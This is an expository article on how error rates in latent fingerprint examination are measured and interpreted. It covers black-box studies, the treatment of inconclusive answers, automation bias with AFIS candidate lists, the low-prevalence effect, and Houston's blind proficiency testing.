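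Different examiners sometimes make the same false exclusion. In the 2011 test, an average of 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs ended in a false exclusion. If these errors fell at random, two examiners would both exclude the same mated pair 0.56% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85% from the actual pattern of answers, so a second examiner has about an 11% chance of repeating a first examiner's false exclusion, instead of 7.5%. In the 2025 test, other examiners reproduced 15% of false exclusions, although only 4.2% of all responses to mated pairs were exclusions. A blind second examination would therefore catch most false exclusions, but it would also require rechecking a very large number of correct ones.

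Examiners also sometimes change their own decisions when they see the same prints again. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, the FBI-Noblis team retested 72 of the 2011 participants about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four false identifications included in the retest but 30% of the false exclusions, so a second look by the same examiner is a weaker check than a look by someone else.

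In the Miami-Dade study, by contrast, examiners repeated only 7% of their own false exclusions. The retest was easier because they had to search the prints of one person instead of three. Examiners may have made some of the original errors by overlooking the right area of a finger or palm rather than by misjudging it.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would never make a false identification or a false exclusion. One participant in the 2011 test came close to this, making no false exclusions but correctly excluding only 5% of the nonmated pairs and identifying 16% of the mated ones. Judged by errors alone, this participant was one of the best in the test, but in a laboratory he or she would leave most usable evidence unused.

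Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the 2011 rates under several rules:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False identification rate | False exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Leave them out | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Count them as errors | 21% | 55% |

Researchers who run black-box studies generally use the top row, which includes inconclusive answers in the denominator but never counts them as errors, and so always gives the lowest rate. The bottom row is extreme because it treats carefully declining to judge a smeared mark as equal to naming an innocent person. Another proposal counts each inconclusive answer as half an error. This gives a figure between the two, but there is little other reason to use it.

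All of these rules treat every inconclusive answer alike. Some critics of the usual practice, including Dror and Langenburg, object that examiners can use "inconclusive" to avoid a difficult decision when a print contains enough information to make one. It is hard to establish whether a print does, because ground truth shows only who left it, not whether the image is clear enough for an examiner to tell.

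Other examiners' answers partly show which identifications an examiner could have made. In the 2011 test, 23.0% of decisions on mated pairs were not identifications even though at least one other examiner correctly identified the same pair. In 4.8% of decisions, the examiner did not make an identification but a majority of the other examiners did. The 23.0% figure probably includes many cases where the lone identification was lucky or rash, so the 4.8% figure is a better estimate of how often examiners missed an identification that an ordinary examiner would have made.

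Luby and Kadane use the same idea for a whole study. Suppose that a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, the cause is the examiners. If all eight agree that one print in four is unusable, the cause is the prints. Real results lie in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies from examiner to examiner (*V*ₑ) and from item to item (*V*ᵢ), and attribute to the examiners the share:

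*V*ₑ / (*V*ₑ + *V*ᵢ)

For the 2011 test, this share is 6.5% on mated pairs and 15.5% on nonmated pairs. A more elaborate model, which accounts for examiners having seen different prints, gives 6.7% and 20.0%. In a similar test of firearms examiners comparing bullets, the simple method attributed about half of the inconclusive answers on mated pairs, and up to 74% on nonmated pairs, to the examiners. Fingerprint examiners thus seem to agree much more about which evidence is too poor to use.

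Part of that difference may come from the choice of test items, as Luby and Kadane acknowledge. Examiners will agree about unusable smudges and perfect prints, so adding many of both to a test increases the variation between items and reduces the share of variation attributed to examiners, even if they handle borderline prints as before.

No single rate can serve every purpose. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* argues that false positive and false negative rates are unsuitable as the main measures when more than two conclusions are possible. A defendant needs to know how often examiners identify the wrong person, while a police force also needs to know how many usable prints they fail to identify. Hicklin and colleagues published the full table of outcomes, so readers can calculate the rate relevant to them.

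### How often an identification is wrong

The 0.1% false identification rate means that about one in every 1,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers ended in an identification. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) misinterprets it as one wrong identification in every 1,000 identifications. That proportion also depends on how many of the compared pairs came from the same finger.

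In the 2025 test, examiners made about 1,770 correct identifications and 23 false ones, so 1.3% of their identifications were wrong, more than six times the 0.2% rate. Four out of five pairs in that test were nonmated, so examiners had far more opportunities to make false identifications than correct ones.

The same examiners would have been wrong in 0.3% of their identifications if half the pairs had been mated, and in nearly 6% if only one in 20 had been. Comparisons submitted by a detective who already has good reason to suspect someone are like the first mixture, while those an examiner makes when working through a long candidate list are like the second. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, as with the refused banknotes, and assumes that examiners' error rates stay the same when the mixture changes.

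### Volunteers and missing answers

Statisticians have objected to how researchers recruit examiners and handle unanswered questions. A fingerprint researcher interviewed for George Washington University's *The Fine Print on Fingerprints* calls the published rates a ballpark estimate from examiners who chose to take part. Examiners who doubt their own ability may decline. Most participants in the 2011 test volunteered, although some employers encouraged or required their staff to join. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and 83% held a professional certificate.

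Certification may affect accuracy less than one would expect. In the 2011 test, certified examiners reached more conclusions than the others, but their accuracy was not significantly different. In Miami-Dade, where fewer than half of the participants were certified, the false identification rate was 2.8% for certified examiners and 3.2% for the others. Experience made more difference there, with a rate of 4.3% among examiners with up to five years in the job and 2.1% among those with more than 15 years. These comparisons cannot settle the objection, because a conscientious examiner without a certificate is more likely to volunteer than a careless one.

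Missing answers could also make examiners look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually analyse only the answers they receive, and *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises them for paying little attention to the missing ones. When the paper appeared, only two black-box studies had released enough information to calculate how many answers were missing for both kinds of error.

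Leaving unanswered comparisons out of the error rate does not bias it if answers go missing at random. But if a test contains 800 easy nonmated comparisons with an error rate of 0.1% and 200 hard ones with a rate of 2%, the true average is 0.48%. If participants skip half of the hard comparisons, the researchers will report 0.31%.

The missing answers in the 2025 test are unlikely to be a selection of the hardest pairs. About 9% of the 15,600 responses expected from its 156 participants are missing, but the software did not let anyone skip a comparison or change the order, so participants could only leave answers out by stopping early. The completion rate was also about 91% for both mated and nonmated pairs. However, the people who stopped early may have been less diligent than those who finished.

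All these participants knew they were taking a test. Ulery and colleagues would have preferred to hide test prints in ordinary casework, but judged this impractical because procedures differed between agencies. People may take more care when they know someone will mark their answers, or less when their answers are anonymous and cannot send anyone to prison.

*Shining a Light on Black Box Studies*, a presentation from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, goes further. It claims that flaws in design and analysis probably lead these studies to underestimate error rates, and that nobody can use them to draw conclusions about a whole discipline. Relying on volunteers and letting them skip questions could plausibly lead to underestimates. It is less clear that the tests as a whole underestimate error rates, because they also left out verification and the other safeguards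 of a working laboratory, and that omission could have raised the rates.

### Averages that hide hard comparisons

A legal objection to the 2025 test is that a court can learn little from its results about the comparison in front of it. Test results would apply to casework only if the latent prints, the comparison tasks, and the examiners' competence and effort were similar. Even then, the average would mix easy comparisons with hard ones. Suppose that 99% of nonmated comparisons have a false identification rate of 0.1% and the remaining 1% have a rate of 10%. The average rate is 0.2%, which would badly mislead a jury in a case that depended on one of the hard comparisons.

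There is good evidence that difficulty matters this much. In one experiment described by the National Institute of Justice, 56 fingerprint experts judged pairs of prints from a set of 200 pairs, half of them matches and half close non-matches. They had to choose between "match" and "non-match", and were right in 91% of 2,282 trials. The 9% error rate is far above those in the black-box studies, partly because nobody could answer "inconclusive". The experts could generally tell when they were likely to be wrong and which pairs other experts would get wrong. A testing body could therefore ask examiners to rate the difficulty of each comparison and publish separate error rates for easy and difficult ones.

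In 2020, Koehler and Liu reported more worrying results from a compulsory proficiency test of 125 fingerprint agencies. The test included two close non-matches, and 15.9% of the agencies got one wrong and 28.1% the other. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, advises attorneys to know these rates when a suspect was found through a database search. Because the test was compulsory, agencies could not choose whether to take part. But two pairs are too few to show how often agencies get close non-matches wrong in general.

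The FBI-Noblis tests also took their nonmated pairs from database searches, yet found false identification rates a hundred times lower. The most likely explanation is that most look-alikes from a search still differ visibly from the latent print, while a few hardly do. How often those few turn up in casework is important but unknown, and none of these tests can measure it because the researchers chose the prints.

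Examiners tend to be cautious when a latent print is poor. In the Miami-Dade study, they made no false identifications on the latent prints that the panel had rated hardest, and called most of those comparisons inconclusive. The greater danger comes from a print that is clear enough to make examiners confident but happens to resemble the wrong finger. A breakdown of results by image quality alone might not reveal this danger.

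### Upper bounds and the researchers' replies

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the evidence for several forensic methods. It praised the design of the 2011 test but wanted courts to hear more than the measured rate of false identification. It excluded inconclusive answers and used the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and concluded that the rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the FBI-Noblis results and one in 18 based on the Miami-Dade results.

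The bound of one in 306 is about twice the measured rate, which is a reasonable allowance for a figure based on six errors. The bound of one in 18 is much harder to use because it includes the possible clerical errors, and the Miami-Dade denominator leaves out most of the occasions when examiners avoided the error. Bounds of this kind allow only for chance variation in the sample, not for the use of volunteers, missing answers or prints that do not resemble casework.

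The National Institute of Justice argues that errors should be rarer in real casework than in the 2011 test, because the researchers deliberately included challenging comparisons and left out verification. Ulery and colleagues, who ran the test, offer their rates only as useful reference estimates. They state that the results do not represent all situations and that no list of American examiners exists from which to draw a representative sample. They add that a large majority of the participants who answered a survey considered the prints representative of casework.

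The reply about verification is strong for clerical errors and individual lapses, which a second examiner would nearly always catch, but weaker for the most misleading pairs, for the reasons given above. The argument that tests are harder than casework has a similar gap, because a test can be harder on average and still contain no pair as deceptive as the worst one that a search of 200 million records will find.

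American judges have still relied on the measured error rates. When Donny Love, accused of bombing a federal courthouse in San Diego, tried to exclude the fingerprint evidence against him, the judge cited the six errors in 4,083 comparisons and refused. That figure was good evidence that examiners can do the task, but jurors could not use it to determine how likely an error was in Love's case.

### Palm prints and handwriting

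In a test of palm prints, as in the fingerprint tests, false exclusions were more common than false identifications. According to *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, 226 examiners returned 12,279 decisions on 526 pairs, with a false identification rate of 0.7% and a false exclusion rate of 9.5%. Examiners seem to set their thresholds mainly to avoid accusing the wrong person, and accept more false exclusions as a result.

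Handwriting examiners erred in the other direction. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested 86 practising forensic document examiners, who compare writing samples to judge whether the same person wrote them. The examiners reached 7,196 conclusions on 180 sets of samples, choosing from five answers: a definite "written by", a definite "not written by", a weaker version of each, and "no conclusion".

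The handwriting examiners wrongly concluded that the same person had written both samples in 3.1% of nonmated comparisons, and that different people had written them in 1.1% of mated comparisons. The 3.1% rate is about 15 times the 0.2% rate for fingerprints in the 2025 test. The five-point scale may lower both handwriting rates, because they exclude cases where an examiner leaned the wrong way without being sure.

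Some of the nonmated samples came from twins, whose handwriting can be unusually similar, like close non-matches in fingerprint comparison. The rate of false "written by" conclusions was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for other writers.

Examiners with less than two years of formal training made more errors, but they also gave more correct definite answers because they were more willing to commit to an answer. Those with more training gave fewer definite answers, but a larger share of them were correct. Training seems to have taught examiners when to withhold a definite answer at least as much as how to see differences.

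These results give little reason to trust signature checks on ballot envelopes. A signature contains far less writing than a page, and an election official usually has less training and time than a forensic examiner. An official who must either accept or reject a signature also can't give the three middle answers that the specialists in the test could use when unsure.

### Testing people who check banknotes

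A person who sorts genuine banknotes from counterfeits can also catch more counterfeits just by rejecting more notes. Suppose two cashiers each examine 100 counterfeits and 100 genuine notes. One rejects 90 counterfeits and 30 genuine notes, while the other rejects 70 counterfeits and 5 genuine notes. If a test reports only the share of counterfeits caught, the first cashier looks better, but the second judges more notes correctly overall, 165 compared with 160. The second would also suit most shops better, because turning away 30% of genuine notes would soon drive customers elsewhere.

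Laboratory tests also contain a much higher proportion of counterfeits than cash in circulation, because measuring detection requires many of them. Participants soon learn to expect counterfeits, whereas a cashier may handle money for years without meeting one. People who have no reason to look for counterfeits will probably miss more of them than people who have been told to find them. A detection rate from such a test is therefore closer to the best that cashiers can do than to what they achieve at a busy till.

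## Experiments on people who work from a machine's output

An examiner with a real candidate list can see which exemplar the software puts first, unlike the participants in the FBI's black-box tests. Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's output automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's advice even though it is wrong. An examiner might skim past the right person in fifteenth place on a candidate list, or accept the wrong person in first place.

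### Candidate lists disguised as casework

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim looked for both errors in working examiners who did not know they were in an experiment. They mixed 3,680 candidate lists into the ordinary work of 23 examiners, who compared prints remotely through a web-based program. All 23 were qualified to give expert evidence in court, and 11 were certified by their professional body.

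The researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, because earlier studies had found that context sways examiners more when the image is poor. They searched each print against a NIST collection of fingerprints from just over 3,000 people. They kept a list of 10 candidates for half of the prints and a list of 20 for the other half.

They then made five versions of each list. One version left out the true match, and the other four placed it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare how they judged the same pair of prints at different places in the list.

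Examiners had to compare every candidate with the latent print, even after finding a match, and report each comparison as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The true match was on half of the lists (1,832), which is probably more often than in casework, where most searches find no match.

### Position and missed matches

Examiners failed to identify 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27.4%), either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive.

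| Place of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34), and the miss rate was almost the same in last place as in first. Participants missed 241 of the 920 matches in first place and 261 of the 912 in other places, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. If every comparison is independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to +6.5 points. A large effect of position is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate one.

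Position did affect how long examiners looked. They spent significantly more time on the true match when it stood first than when the same print stood lower down. Shorter comparisons also ended in a miss more often. Dror and Wertheim combined these observations in a statistical model that predicts the chance of a miss from the time an examiner spent and the place of the match. Taking the times as seconds, their published coefficients give these predictions:

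| Time spent on the comparison | Predicted misses, match in first place | Predicted misses, match lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 42% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 34% | 39% |
| 130 seconds | 29% | 29% |
| 300 seconds | 24% | 20% |

In quick comparisons, a match lower in the list was more likely to go unrecognised. In slow comparisons, the model estimates that a match lower in the list was slightly less likely to be missed, which helps to explain why position made no difference overall.

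The evidence on viewing time is weaker than the comparison of the four places, because the researchers assigned the places at random but the examiners decided how long to look. Examiners may hurry over the first candidate for different reasons than over the fifteenth, for example because they are already sure of the answer. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that they found only a correlation between time and errors. An experiment that also assigned time limits at random would show whether haste causes examiners to miss low-ranked matches.

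The miss rate is high compared with the black-box studies. About 273 of the 502 misses were false exclusions, which amount to 15% of the true matches, compared with 7.5% in the 2011 FBI-Noblis test. The difference could arise because examiners work less carefully when they do not know they are being tested, or because Dror and Wertheim deliberately avoided good latent prints.

### Strangers at the top of the list

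The examiners made 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of all comparisons. Most involved the first or second candidate on the list. Some occurred even though the true match was on the same list. This happened four times on the lists of 20, and each time the true match ranked below the candidate the examiner wrongly identified.

Many of the 49 false identifications were probably slips. In 37 cases, the examiner had reported more than one identification on the same list, although everyone knew that a list could contain at most one match. Examiners who discussed this with the researchers suggested double clicks, or pressing the identification button out of habit when they meant to exclude. Without these cases, 12 false identifications remain, or 0.02% of comparisons. Each of the 12 comes from a different list, so the rate is about one list in 300, which is a more useful measure of how often a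 search ends with the wrong name.

Dror and Wertheim published both counts because bias can itself cause slips, if examiners pay less attention when they expect a certain answer. The 12 remaining errors still cluster near the top of the lists. This pattern is statistically significant for lists of 10 (p = 0.007) but only suggestive for lists of 20 (p = 0.09). None of the 12 errors occurred on a list of 20 that contained the true match.

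The clustering has two possible explanations. Examiners may trust a candidate more because the software ranks it first, or the software may put first the strangers' prints that most resemble the latent print, which would mislead examiners even if they saw no ranks. Dror and Wertheim reject the second explanation, arguing that if resemblance caused the errors, examiners would not pick a stranger's print from a list that also contained the true match, which is more similar still.

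That argument is not convincing, because the examiners failed to recognise more than a quarter of the true matches. An examiner who misses the true match may well then mistake the non-matching print most similar to the latent print for a match, and the software tends to rank that print near the top. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to shuffle the non-matching prints as well as move the true match.

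The small database also limits these results, because a search of 3,000 people returns far fewer close non-matches than the FBI searches behind the 2011 test and *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*. Dror and Wertheim warn against reading their 0.09% as an error rate for casework. Rank might also influence examiners differently on a list full of look-alikes, where they have more reason to look for guidance.

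Some agencies let examiners stop once they have made an identification. Under that rule, an examiner who wrongly accepted the first candidate would never reach the true match further down the list, and so could not notice the conflict.

### Changing the scores as well

Dror and Wertheim repeated the experiment twice with new prints. In one version, they raised the high similarity scores and lowered the low ones on some lists, and shuffled the candidates on others. In the other, they combined both changes with moving the true match up or down the list.

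| | Position only | Scores and order | Scores, order and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 55,200 | 55,200 | 55,220 |
| True matches | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| True matches missed | 27.4% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| Overall effect on misses | None found | More misses on shuffled lists | None found |

In the experiment on scores and order, stretching the scores made no significant difference to misses, while shuffling the candidates raised the odds of a miss by about 47%. Shuffling also gave each moved print the score for its new position, which lowered the true match's average score from 2,936 to 1,539. Examiners may therefore have missed more matches because of the lower rank, the lower score or both. They missed fewer matches when scores were higher, especially in quick comparisons, and Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners deferred to the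 score when hurried.

The 31 false identifications in that experiment also clustered near the top of the list and tended to follow short comparisons. On lists of 10, examiners made more false identifications when the researchers had shuffled the order. This is some evidence that rank itself influences examiners, because the first candidate on a shuffled list is usually not the most similar one. However, the evidence rests on only 16 errors, too few to test whether those on the shuffled lists clustered at the top.

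The experiment that combined all the changes gives little support to the earlier results. Order, score range, list length and position each had no overall effect on misses, and position did not affect the time examiners spent on the true match (p = 0.30). The researchers then fitted a model with several interacting factors, whose main effects were the opposite of what they had predicted: misses increased with longer comparisons and were less likely when the match was below first place. They had selected this model by removing terms that did not improve the fit, which can easily produce a model that reflects chance patterns. The safest reading is that the link between haste, position and misses appeared in one experiment and did not reappear when the researchers changed more things at once.

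Later accounts often simplify these results. The abstract of *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), the journal article on the first experiment, reports that position affected false exclusions and inconclusive results but omits the condition about quick comparisons. The US Department of Justice's summary of Dror and Wertheim describes examiners as "unaffected by the scores", although the true match's score was related to misses in one experiment and to comparison time in another.

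Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners more often identified whichever print was listed first, whether or not it was the match. Examiners identified 74% of true matches listed first and 71% of those listed elsewhere, a difference within the range of chance. They did wrongly identify other people's prints more often when those prints were listed first, but this pattern is based on at most 49 errors, and the prints' rank may not have caused them.

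### When advice comes as a score or an answer

In a related experiment with faces, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people recruited online to compare a surveillance image of a robber with three similar-looking and presumably innocent men. The researchers randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which supposedly came from facial recognition software. Participants rated the man with the highest score as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two.

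The scores affected how similar the faces seemed to participants but not whom they picked. Of the 110 who named one of the three men, 34.5% chose the man with a score of 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84. Information about the candidates' past had more influence. In a second task, participants most often picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before.

The participants were members of the public, and many may have paid little attention. When the researchers asked them afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. People who barely noticed the scores were unlikely to be swayed by them, so more attentive participants might have shown a stronger effect.

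In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) told 56 American examiners that each exemplar was the first candidate from a search of a million records. Because every examiner received the same information, the experiment cannot show what they would have decided about a print with a lower rank or no rank. The researchers were studying personality and stress, and found that examiners under more stress made more identifications. These extra identifications were correct because the researchers had chosen borderline pairs from the same finger, but a stressed examiner who lowers the threshold might also accept more similar prints from different fingers.

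Experiments in other fields have found both much larger and very small effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

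By contrast, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people rarely followed a program. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the program's prediction and could change their own, but they changed only a minority of their predictions. They knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, and they had already committed to an answer.

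The fingerprint results lie between these extremes. The radiologists received a specific answer from a product they had learned to trust, whereas fingerprint examiners receive a list of candidates with no claim that the first is the right person. Examiners who follow ACE-V also study the latent print before they see any candidates, which gives them some of the protection that the people predicting reoffending had. But they learn each exemplar's rank before forming an opinion about that exemplar.

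Examiners can also come to trust the ranking through experience. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, worry that if 95% of hits are the top-ranked candidate, examiners will pay less attention to the rest of the list or skip it. That figure is realistic for a good modern program. In NIST's collection exercise, the Innovatrics program ranked the right person first in 95% of the searches that returned that person. Dror and Wertheim put only half of the true matches in first place, so their examiners had less reason to ignore lower-ranked candidates.

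### When matches are rare, or nearly certain

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and mammogram reading. The base-rate calculation used fixed error rates, but in these tasks the error rates change with the proportion of cases that contain the target.

Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, tested 287 people on 100 pairs of fingerprints each. Matches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs, depending on the participant. Participants missed more matches when matches were rare and wrongly accepted more non-matching pairs when matches were common, but only in the half of the group who learned after each pair whether they had been right.

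The change came mainly from a shift in the participants' threshold rather than from any loss of ability to tell the prints apart. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* explains that moving an examiner's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Software has the same trade-off.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, asked whether training protects against this effect. They gave 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, 100 pairs of fingerprints each and told them after each pair whether their answer was right.

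| | 50% matches | 90% matches |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs wrongly accepted | 45% | 70% |
| Matching pairs missed | 29% | 13% |

The students were slightly better than the untrained participants at telling matches from non-matches, but their thresholds shifted just as much. Growns and colleagues also had some participants rate the similarity of five areas of each print before they answered. This method improves face comparison but made no measurable difference here.

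The shift makes sense for someone who wants to minimize errors. If the people who saw 90% matches had kept the error rates of those who saw 50%, they would have missed about 26 matches and accepted 4 or 5 non-matches, or about 31 errors in 100 pairs. Instead they missed about 12 matches and accepted 7 non-matches, or 19 errors. But in a police laboratory, accepting 7 non-matches instead of 4 or 5 implicates more innocent people, so the threshold with the fewest errors may be the wrong one to use.

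None of this proves that working examiners behave the same way. The participants could answer only "same person" or "different people", while examiners can call a difficult pair inconclusive. Half of the students had no training in fingerprint work, and the others averaged less than five months of it. Experts also start from a very different threshold for declaring a match. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, which tested whether people notice a gorilla hidden in a fingerprint, experts made no false matches and missed 14% of true ones, while novices had a false match rate of 25% and missed 34% of true matches. Because experts start with almost no false matches, a shift in their threshold might add few. Growns and colleagues nevertheless think that professionals are probably affected, because qualified doctors and security staff have shown the effect in other tasks.

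Feedback is another difference. Examiners seldom learn who left a print, and Growns and Kukucka found no effect in people who received no feedback. But examiners do hear whether a colleague agreed with them, and may eventually learn of other evidence in a case. An experiment with working examiners could test whether such partial and sometimes mistaken feedback is enough to shift a threshold.

Growns and colleagues expect false identifications to be the main danger because they think examiners see matching pairs much more often than non-matching ones. Candidate lists, however, contain mostly non-matching pairs. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, only 3.3% of the comparisons were matches, although half of the lists contained one. If the effect occurs in examiners, working through candidate lists should make them miss more true matches.

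Second examiners face the reverse condition when they verify only identifications. If false identifications occurred at the 1.3% rate in the FBI's 2025 test, they would be rarer than the non-matches in either experiment, so a verifier could easily come to expect agreement. The second examiners in Miami-Dade accepted no false identifications, but they saw too few to settle the question.

A cashier who re-examines notes that a machine has refused is in a similar position. When nearly all of them turn out to be genuine, the cashier has good reason to accept the next one, and may return a counterfeit to circulation even though the machine correctly refused it.

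Attempts to remove the effect in other fields have mostly failed. Growns and colleagues list studies in which letting people correct their answers, slowing them down or warning them explicitly had little success. Inserting occasional bursts of cases in which the usually rare target is common has worked better. So has having two people examine each image independently, in a study of mammogram reading.

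### Correcting a machine's text or keying it afresh

Staff who check the output of a handwriting recognition system also search for rare errors. An institution can have them correct the machine's text beside the image or type the text from the image alone. Correcting is usually quicker when the machine is accurate, but it shows staff a possible answer before they have read the handwriting themselves.

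A hypothetical archive with 1,000 handwritten dates shows how work can become faster without becoming more accurate. Suppose operators take 6 seconds to key a date and get 1% of dates wrong, while the machine gets 3% wrong. Checking one of the machine's dates takes 3 seconds, and correcting a wrong one takes another 6.

| Method | Time | Wrong dates left |
|---|---|---|
| Operators key every date from the image | 100 minutes | 10 |
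| Operators correct the machine's dates and catch 90% of its errors | 53 minutes | 3 |
| Operators correct the machine's dates and catch 50% of its errors | 52 minutes | 15 |

Correcting saves almost half of the time in either case, so an archive that measured only speed could not tell the good result from the bad one. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *u* the share of its errors that operators leave in place and *k* the error rate of keying afresh, correcting leaves fewer errors when:

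*m* × *u* < *k*

This assumes that operators do not introduce new errors while checking. With the rates above, correcting is more accurate than keying only if operators catch more than two-thirds of the machine's errors.

As a machine becomes less accurate, correcting its output stops being more accurate than keying the dates afresh long before it stops being faster. If the machine got 20% of the dates wrong and operators caught 90% of those errors, correcting would take 68 minutes and leave 20 wrong dates, while keying afresh would take 100 minutes and leave 10. If the machine got only 0.5% wrong, 5 errors would remain even if the operators caught none, so keying afresh would be both slower and less accurate.

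The value of *u* is probably higher for plausible wrong dates than for obvious misspellings. It may also rise as the machine improves. If the low prevalence effect applies to this work, an operator will overlook a larger share of the wrong dates when one date in 200 is wrong than when one in 10 is. Halving the machine's error rate would then remove less than half of the errors that remain after checking.

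An archive that needs very accurate dates could combine the two methods. Operators would key each date without seeing the machine's version, and a program would compare the two versions and send any disagreement to another person. In the example, about 40 dates would need another look, bringing the total time to about 104 minutes. If the operators and the machine made errors independently, at most about one wrong date would remain. More would remain if both tended to misread the same ambiguous digit, such as a 1 that looks like a 7.

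## Records from systems in use

An archive can learn how many wrong dates its operators leave in place by having someone else key a sample again. Most institutions instead record things like how many prints they searched or signatures they refused. These records cover people doing their ordinary jobs, often over thousands of cases, but they rarely include the right answers. A laboratory that wants an error rate from its own casework has to plant cases whose answers it already knows. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has planted cases since 2015 and extended the practice to fingerprint comparison in November 2017.

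### How Houston disguises a test case

Accredited laboratories must give their analysts regular proficiency tests, but analysts can usually recognize a test by its odd packaging and paperwork. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 American study in which laboratories received both open tests and samples disguised as routine work. False positives and false negatives were both more common on the disguised samples.

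In Houston, a Quality Division separate from the laboratory sections prepares the cases. For a fingerprint comparison, a member of staff touches a clean, smooth surface, varying the pressure and sometimes twisting the fingers. The division brings out the prints with black powder, lifts them with tape and sticks them to a card of the type police officers use. It adds a case number from the police records system, a Houston address and a sketch of where an officer supposedly found the prints.

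The person who left the print in a planted case must also be in the database, so the local AFIS administrator let the centre register five sets of exemplars under false names. Staff are in the state and federal databases under their real names, and a search there would expose the test. The division therefore invents only property crimes and other non-violent offences, for which examiners normally search only the local database, so the planted cases do not test searches of the larger databases, where close non-matches are more common.

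Small details have revealed that some cases were planted. Analysts in other sections noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff began to write messily or with their non-dominant hand. Someone looking for prints on a crowbar found them in places that a person using it would not touch. Analysts receive a Starbucks gift card for correctly reporting a planted case and lose a dollar for a wrong guess. The reward helps the division improve its disguises, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it also made analysts unusually alert to the programme.

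By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 107 planted comparison cases. They reported one as a test because its paperwork named the Quality Division. They reported no others, but may have suspected some.

Supplies for planted fingerprint cases cost $20 in 2018, while the section's external proficiency tests cost $6,060. Staff time is a larger expense than supplies, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme covering every section needs at least two full-time employees. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the Houston programme, acknowledges that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find the programme hard to copy.

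### What counts as a satisfactory result

Houston's analysts completed 901 planted cases across all sections between September 2015 and December 2018, and Hundl and colleagues class every one as satisfactory. But a satisfactory fingerprint result does not always mean that the examiner found the right person. If a search produces no hit, a manager checks the candidate list, and the result is still satisfactory if the print's donor is not on it. This is a fair way to judge examiners, but in a real case the search would still have failed to identify the person who left the print.

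CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* summarises the results for 376 prints in 144 planted cases, submitted over about two and a half years. Examiners never associated a print with the wrong person. When the software listed the right person, they missed that person only twice. But for 41% of the prints, the finding was no match even though the person who left the print was in the database.

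The researchers also scored the quality of 373 of the prints with a computer program, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Good prints (above 65) | Bad prints (45–65) | Ugly prints (below 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prints | 133 | 114 | 126 |
| Correct | 67.7% | 54.4% | 31.0% |
| No match, although the source was in the database | 27.8% | 43.0% | 52.4% |
| Inconclusive | 4.5% | 2.6% | 16.7% |
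| Wrong person | 0% | 0% | 0% |

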